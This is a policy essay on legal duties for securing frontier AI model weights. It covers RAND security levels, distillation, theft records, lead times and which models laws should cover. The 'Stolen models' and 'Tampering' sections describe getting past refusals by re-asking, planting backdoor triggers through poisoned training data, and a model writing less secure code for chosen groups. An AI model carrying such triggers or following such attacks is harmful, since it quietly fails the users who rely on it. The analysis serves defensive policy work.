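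A developer could trigger the requirement before its secure site is ready. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If a developer crossed the threshold in 2027 and its secure site opened in 2029, the developer would have to shelve its best model or break the law for two years.

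Congress could avoid this by setting two triggers. The first would depend on what a developer expected its next models to do, and would require it to start building the secure site. The second would depend on what a finished model could do, and would give the developer six months to move the weights there, in line with the task force's target. The weights would still be exposed during those six months, so the developer should already be at SL4 when that period begins. Someone other than the developer would have to test for the second trigger, because a company that decides when its own expensive duty starts has an obvious incentive to find that its model hasn't met the trigger.

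## Would securing the weights protect what matters

A developer that reached SL5 would block only one way for a rival state to catch up. The rival could also steal research ideas, train on the model's answers (distillation) or develop a comparable model itself. If those methods work nearly as well as stealing the weights, an expensive legal duty to protect weights would do little to slow the rival.

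| Route | What the rival gets | How long it stays useful | Would SL4 or SL5 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A working model, ready to run and adapt | Until the rival's own models catch up, probably within a year at the recent pace | SL4 should stop most routine state operations, and SL5 plausibly most top-priority ones |
| Stealing research ideas | A better way to build models, if the rival has the chips and engineers | Weeks to several years | Only in part, because ideas are also in documents, conversations and people's heads |
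| Distillation | Some of the skills of a model it can query | Until better models overtake those skills | No, if the developer sells access. An isolated, unreleased model is much safer |
| Independent work | Whatever its own researchers can build | Indefinitely, since each result supports the next | No |

Stealing weights is the fastest route, and it helps with two others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A thief could also distill the stolen model without limit, because the developer would have no account to block.

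A foreign intelligence service would want more from developers than their weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, points out that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them more attractive targets. A list of 10,000 flaws at 10 kilobytes each would be 100 megabytes. An attacker could copy it over the one-megabyte-a-second link in RAND's example in under two minutes, whereas a two-terabyte weight file would take 23 days. A mandate that covered only weights could still let developers keep that list on an ordinary server.

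### Why ideas are harder to contain than files

According to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing a technique that halved its computing needs would give a rival roughly eight months of average progress in methods, and the rival could use the technique in later models too. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how soon others discovered the same technique or a better one.

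A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its engineers need to discuss ideas and put them into code. The best ideas may also be very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Limiting outgoing data is one of the better ways to protect a huge file such as a model's weights, but it doesn't prevent the leak of an idea that fits in a sentence.

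RAND has responded with a second scale, which sets five insight security levels (ISLs) for the same five classes of attacker. RAND drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack techniques, six of them specific to ideas, such as coaxing secrets out of an employee in conversation. Each level assumes that the company has already protected the underlying model's weights adequately.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
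|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion alarms on important devices |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter, monitoring for unusual staff behavior |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Encryption between compartments, limits on foreign travel, review of what staff publish |
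| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings, cleared staff, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk. They rated some techniques, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. They largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed about physical defenses at the top. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential.

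ISL5 could easily make a developer lose more progress than it saves. It bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND leaves companies to weigh this tradeoff, and suggests that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

A foreign intelligence service that couldn't get past a developer's weight defenses might recruit a researcher there instead. An SL4 mandate would then divert some theft rather than prevent it. That would still be an improvement, because the service would have to build a model from what the researcher told it, but counting the weight thefts prevented would overstate the benefit.

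### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

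The agencies alleged that the companies avoided detection by opening fraudulent accounts, sending requests through resellers that strip out identifying data, and switching routes automatically when a provider blocked one. In some prompts, the companies allegedly asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can expose reasoning that the developer meant to hide. On Beijing's role, the advisory said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on the country's AI development.

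Distillation is common and legal in many settings. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

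Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs much.

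Lambert gives the most specific reasons for doubt in *How distillation is used today*. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps most when a model enters a new field, because it supplies a first set of good examples, typically on the order of a million. Developers must then do much more training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. As that stage grows, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance.

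Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, and the dates support this. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Moonshot may well have queried Fable, as the agencies allege, but it may not have had time to learn much from it.

The volume of copying is harder to dismiss. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three of the six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had drawn at least 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fake accounts. By Lambert's measure, that is enough for several sets of first examples, if the answers were good. The agencies have strong evidence that companies collected answers, but it is weak evidence of how much better the resulting models became. The best test would be to cut off access and see whether the gap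 widened.

Neither SL4 nor SL5 would do much about distillation, because the distiller uses the same channel as a paying customer. Developers can check identities and look for suspicious patterns. The agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but The Next Web objects that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers without knowing why. Lohn finds it uncertain whether distillation violates US statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

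A distilled model is also less valuable to an attacker than stolen weights. The White House said in an April memo that distillers don't reproduce a model's full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation weakens the case for guarding a model that anyone can query, but it hardly affects the case for guarding one that the developer keeps to itself. Lohn says China would have to steal Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to find out what it can do.

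### The public record of theft

The clearest conviction was for stealing ideas and designs rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while working with Chinese technology companies.

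As far as anyone has disclosed, the known intrusions at developers also didn't reach the weights. In early 2023 a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. The public didn't learn of the break-in until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. In the Mythos Preview break-in of April 2026, the intruders apparently only used the model. Also in spring 2026, leaked source code for Anthropic's coding tool exposed a routine the company used to sabotage attempts to copy its product.

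As of December 2026, no government or developer is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole frontier weights. This is strong evidence against a theft only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen weights. If a theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of confirmation should lower their estimate to about 9 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, their estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

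The lower figure seems more realistic, given how long OpenAI's much less serious break-in stayed private. Court cases are also a skewed sample, because prosecutors can arrest an engineer in California much more easily than a hacker in Beijing. The record therefore shows that insiders steal AI secrets, but not that they are a bigger threat to weights than foreign hackers are.

If Chinese companies had the weights of the best American models, they would have less reason to send millions of queries through fraudulent accounts, and their public models would probably be closer to the American ones. The queries and the remaining gap therefore make it somewhat less likely that these companies have obtained stolen weights. This is almost no evidence of whether a military or intelligence laboratory has a copy, because such a laboratory would have good reasons to hide one from Chinese companies as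 well as from Americans.

### What a few months are worth

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the gap between these and the best closed models gives a rough measure of how long a stolen model would keep its advantage. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

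The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular text ranking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly behind the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

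These comparisons use released models, but a thief would prefer an unreleased one. Suppose a rival is six months behind a developer's public model, and the developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one. Stealing the public model would gain the rival six months, and stealing the internal one would gain it nine. Neither theft looks likely to end the American lead permanently, so anyone who expects steady progress can reasonably doubt that SL5 is worth its price.

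Supporters of strong security answer that progress may speed up. If AI systems took over AI research and made it five times faster, a six-month lead would contain 30 months of progress at the old rate. A theft that closed that lead would gain the attacker far more than one that closed a six-month lead today.

Faster research would also make the stolen copy go out of date sooner, because the developer would make six months' worth of further progress in about five weeks. The thief could keep up only if the stolen model could do the research itself and the thief had enough chips to run many copies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, and that labs with less are unlikely to find new ones faster. Export controls on chips and security for weights support each other, because a thief with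 few chips gets less research out of a stolen model.

The evidence that AI is already speeding up research is mixed. IFP reported in August that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months, and cited a simple forecast that AI would do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models. Epoch's independent tests had shown no recent speedup by August, but in November Epoch reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend.

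A short lead is also useful to people who don't want to race. IFP wants to extend the American lead partly to gain time for managing the risks of automated research. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months fixing a dangerous model and still be ahead. If a rival has stolen that model, the same pause may put the developer behind, so its managers and the government would face more pressure to skip it.

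Lohn thinks China is mostly aiming for cheap models that spread widely rather than the most capable model regardless of expense. If so, a lead of a few months may matter less to Beijing than Americans assume. But Lohn also expects the motive for theft to grow as the best models become useful for cyber operations, where even a short advantage has military value. A state that has a superior hacking model for six months can break into networks and remain there long after others have matched the model.

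### Stolen models without safeguards

A stolen model would also run without its developer's safeguards, though open-weight models already create much of this danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but asking again a few times got past the refusals. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

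In July, AISI put the two models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, so the gap isn't shrinking steadily. AISI regards these months as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. A theft would shorten or eliminate that time.

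The damage would depend on who had the stolen weights. An intelligence service might guard them closely and use the model carefully against a few targets. If the service lost control of the weights, or if a criminal group had stolen them, anyone could end up running the model. Securing the weights can't prevent a dangerous ability from spreading forever, but a six-month delay could be enough to repair hospital systems or improve screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

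### Tampering

An attacker might choose to change a model rather than copy it. A hidden trigger could make the model write insecure code for particular customers, or ignore an intrusion when a certain phrase appears. The harm would depend little on which country had the better models, and could even be greater for that country, because more of its hospitals, banks and military offices would rely on them.

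Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a trigger. Those experiments made fairly small models produce gibberish, which is much easier than planting a subtle flaw in a carefully tested frontier model. The security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote more vulnerable code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, but the finding illustrates how a model can fail a chosen group while working normally for everyone else.

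Some defenses against theft also protect against tampering. Limits on who can access the weights, two-person rules and signed software all make it harder to alter a model secretly. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help, because the harmful material comes in from outside and may be tiny. A developer could protect its weights very well against theft and still train on data that a foreign intelligence service had corrupted.

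California's law and the FRONTIER Act both mention unauthorized modification of weights as well as their transfer. But an attacker can alter a model without accessing its weights, by planting documents on public websites that the developer then uses for training. To cover that attack, a law would have to require developers to protect their training data and check its source, even for models whose weights they plan to publish.

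## Which developers and models to cover

Lawmakers could decide who must comply with a security law based on the computing power used to build a model, what its developer earns or spends, or what the model can do. They could also let an agency name the models it wants protected. A good rule would cover the models a foreign intelligence service would most want, be hard to avoid, and keep working as AI changes.

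### What each test measures

Most American rules start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Compute is a decent first indicator of which models are worth stealing, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so it can have defenses ready before there is a model to steal.

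Outsiders can't easily check how much compute a model used. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026 put only three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the top three, although its hacking abilities had already alarmed the White House. Mythos may have used less than 10^26, but it seems more likely that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to estimate its compute. A regulator would need developers to report their compute, as they would under SAFE-AI.

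A developer could avoid a simple compute test by training in stages. The FRONTIER Act therefore includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, as does the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on a larger model's answers, is harder to count. The new model could take only 10^25 operations to train and might inherit much of the larger one's skill. The larger model's compute probably wouldn't count, because the new model isn't a modification of it. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that part.

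A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly, and it can end up covering too many models or too few. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California's frontier AI working group that a law without updates may soon stop covering what its drafters intended. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and most of those 200 will presumably be far from the best. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given performance. If that amount keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 x 10^25 in two years.

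The FRONTIER Act can correct only one of these errors, because the text Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower them. This limit matters less for rival states than for criminal groups. A rival state mostly wants the best models, and those will probably keep using more compute, so raising the thresholds makes sense. But a criminal group could do as much damage with a dangerous model that took little compute to train. California's law leaves all changes to the legislature, which receives yearly recommendations from the state's technology department, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

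Revenue is a much worse guide to what a thief would want, because a laboratory can build a highly capable model before it has sold anything. It does show whether a company can afford security, which a law can reasonably consider. Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act reduces this lag by adding up revenue from the past 36 months and recalculating every month.

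Development spending is a better criterion, since a company that spends billions on AI probably has something worth taking. It is also hard to hide from investors and auditors. It fails when someone builds a frontier model cheaply. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 tries to address this by covering models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters meant to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it probably cost much more.

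A capability test comes closest to measuring what a thief wants. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses one. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and has the NSA's director set the threshold. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. A security law would need a broader test, since hacking ability is only one reason to steal a model.

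Secrecy makes the order's test harder to game, because a developer can't aim for a score just below a threshold it doesn't know. It also makes planning difficult, because a company that needs years to build an SL4 site can't wait for a secret test result before starting. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted early notice of whether their models were likely to qualify, while officials would share the threshold only "as appropriate". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the government could widen or narrow coverage without telling the public. Officials could publish the abilities they test and the approximate level at which a model would be covered, while keeping the questions secret.

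The framework that agencies wrote under the order is even vaguer. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House still had not published it by mid-October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so for now a developer can avoid the test by not submitting its model. A mandatory version would require someone other than the developer to run the tests.

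The last option is to let an agency designate models. The EU's AI Office can already do this for models below the EU's 10^25 threshold. California considered and dropped a slower version, in which the attorney general would have reported on risky smaller developers but covering them would have required a new law. Designation is hard to evade and stays useful as AI changes, because officials can respond to a surprising model without changing the law.

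Designation is also the easiest test to abuse. The June export letter in effect designated two Anthropic models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help prevent abuse. But officials might have to keep some designations confidential, because announcing one for an unreleased model would reveal to foreign spies that the model exists.

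### Three developers under the rules

Consider three invented developers, with revenue and spending added up over three years:

- A large commercial lab has a closed model trained on 8 x 10^26 operations, $40 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending.
- A research lab has a closed model trained on 2 x 10^26 operations, $40 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending.
- An open-weight developer has a model trained on 5 x 10^25 operations, $900 million in revenue ($600 million of it last year) and $2 billion in AI spending.

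| Rule | Threshold | Commercial lab | Research lab | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI (RAND's design) | Top tier above 10^26; middle tier from 10^23 | Top tier | Top tier | Middle tier |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Above 10^26, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Above 10^26, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yes | No | No |
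| California, New York and Illinois, "large" | Above 10^26 and more than $500 million in revenue last year | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | 10^25, or designation | Yes | Yes, if it offers the model in Europe | Yes, if it offers the model in Europe |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified test; closed models only | Probably | Depends on the test | No |

The result for the research lab is the most troubling. The lab has a model well above the compute threshold and meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers, but it misses the revenue test by a little over $10 million. Under SAFE-AI, Mitch and colleagues would put it in the tier that must withstand state attackers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report a theft of its weights within 72 hours, but it would not have to publish a framework explaining how it protects them.

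One $11 million contract would move the lab into the large class. After the act's first-year grace period, the lab would then have 90 days to publish a framework. The contract would not make the model more attractive to a thief. Congress probably wants the revenue test to spare small firms, but a company that has spent $1.5 billion on AI is not small in the relevant sense. The simplest remedy would be to drop the revenue test for the security duty and keep it for the act's other duties.

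The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June discussion draft counted a developer as a "frontier developer" only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so the research lab would not even have had to report a theft.

The open-weight developer, by contrast, earns enough to count as large under every American revenue test, but it uses too little compute to fall into any of the "large" classes. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, its model should be about as good as one trained with 10^26 operations eight months earlier, which may be close enough to the frontier to matter.

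No single test works well for all three developers, but a law could apply several in order. A compute or spending threshold could determine who must register, reach SL3 and let outsiders test its models. A capability test could then determine which of those models need SL4, and designation could cover the few that the thresholds miss. Both closed labs would then have to register before training began, and the research lab would need SL4 only if its model proved capable enough.

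### Internal models and unfinished ones

A duty that began at release would miss models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. It covers a developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a large developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models, whether or not it sells them. Every three months, large developers would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California's *SB 53* requires similar summaries.

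The White House framework does less. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A company that kept its best model for its own research might never submit it. During the 30-day review, the framework reportedly requires secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model. These protections are useful, but a thief could avoid them by stealing the model before the review begins.

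During training, developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a failure. The FRONTIER Act's wording may leave many of them out. It defines model weights as numbers in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The research lab's run takes 2 x 10^26, so on a literal reading the Act covers no checkpoint from the first half. A thief who stole the halfway checkpoint could finish the training with half the compute. A court might well decide that the checkpoint is part of a frontier model in progress, but Congress could settle this by counting the compute the developer plans to use.

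Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by regulating large developers rather than particular models. A duty on the whole company could cover checkpoints, distilled models, and its list of undisclosed software flaws. The company would still need permission to protect unimportant models less strictly, or it would waste money securing models nobody wants to steal. The question of which models matter would therefore remain, but a regulator could settle it in the company's security plan rather than in the statute.

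### Copies that someone else holds

The FRONTIER Act regulates the developer that trained a model, so it would not directly require a cloud company that hosts the model to protect its copy of the weights. The same gap would appear if that developer went bankrupt and sold the weights to a firm that had never trained a frontier model.

Current state laws have this gap too. CSIS found that the California and New York laws put duties only on developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that run large computing clusters, but mainly by making them check who their customers were.

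Congress could make the developer responsible for every copy of a model's weights, leaving it to require protection from other holders by contract. That is simple to enforce, but a young laboratory has little power to dictate terms to a giant cloud company. Congress could instead require anyone with a full, nonpublic copy of the weights to protect it to the required level. Most customers would have no such duty, because they send questions to the model and never receive the weights. A bank or defense contractor that ran a covered model on its own servers would have to meet the standard.

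Few such customers could reach SL4, so developers would probably stop giving them full copies of the best models. That would leave fewer places to steal the models from, but organizations that can't send their data to an outside service would have to settle for a weaker model or a secure site shared by several customers.

### Open-weight models before and after release

Stealing a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires frameworks to cover only "nonpublic" weights. The White House framework goes further and excludes open models altogether, stating that nothing in it restricts them after release.

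The exclusion does little about the open models that most worry Washington, since Chinese companies make many of them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A security duty would not suit these models either, because their developers publish the weights. Nolan reports that the exclusion could reduce regulatory trouble for American companies trying to catch up, but that others fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

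Protecting a model before its weights are published can still be worthwhile. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in final tests may decide not to publish, but that does little good if someone has already stolen the weights. An attacker could also plant a hidden flaw in the model shortly before release, and everyone who downloaded it would get the flaw. Some developers also publish a small model while keeping a larger one private, and the larger one can still be worth protecting.

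The benefit of SL4 would usually be modest, however. If a developer plans to publish in two months, a thief gets the weights only about two months early. SL3, with strong checks against tampering, seems a more sensible requirement for a model its developer really will publish. The law should treat the weights as secret until they are public, because otherwise any company could escape the stricter rules by announcing a release and then postponing it.

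### When a model is overtaken

Under the FRONTIER Act, an old model stays covered until the Under Secretary raises the threshold above the compute used to train it, even though a model can lose most of what makes it worth stealing within a year. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds only every two years, and an increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule. A model that became obsolete just after a review could therefore stay covered for another two and a half years, plus the time it takes to write the rule.

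The strictest duties should lapse sooner than that, because protecting an obsolete model at SL4 takes guards, testers and secure hardware that could protect its successor. The Center for American Progress describes "frontier" as a moving benchmark, relative to the most advanced models of the day. A legal definition along those lines would automatically end these duties for old models.

But the law would do better to compare them with the best model a thief could get without stealing, which is usually the best open-weight one. Suppose a closed model falls from first place to fifth, and the four ahead of it are also closed. A foreign government that can't get any of the four would still gain a great deal by stealing the fifth. The EU's code of practice, for example, exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

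The regulator, rather than the developer, should make that comparison, and it should use private tests. Open models look closer to closed ones on public benchmarks than on private ones, so relying on public scores could end protection several months too early.

Some old models deserve protection for other reasons. Their weights may reveal training methods that the company still uses, or serve as the starting point for a newer model. If hospitals and banks still rely on one, an attacker could do a lot of harm by tampering with it, even if it isn't worth stealing. For these models, the duty could drop from SL4 to SL3 once an open-weight model had caught up, and end only when the developer published the weights or securely deleted every copy.
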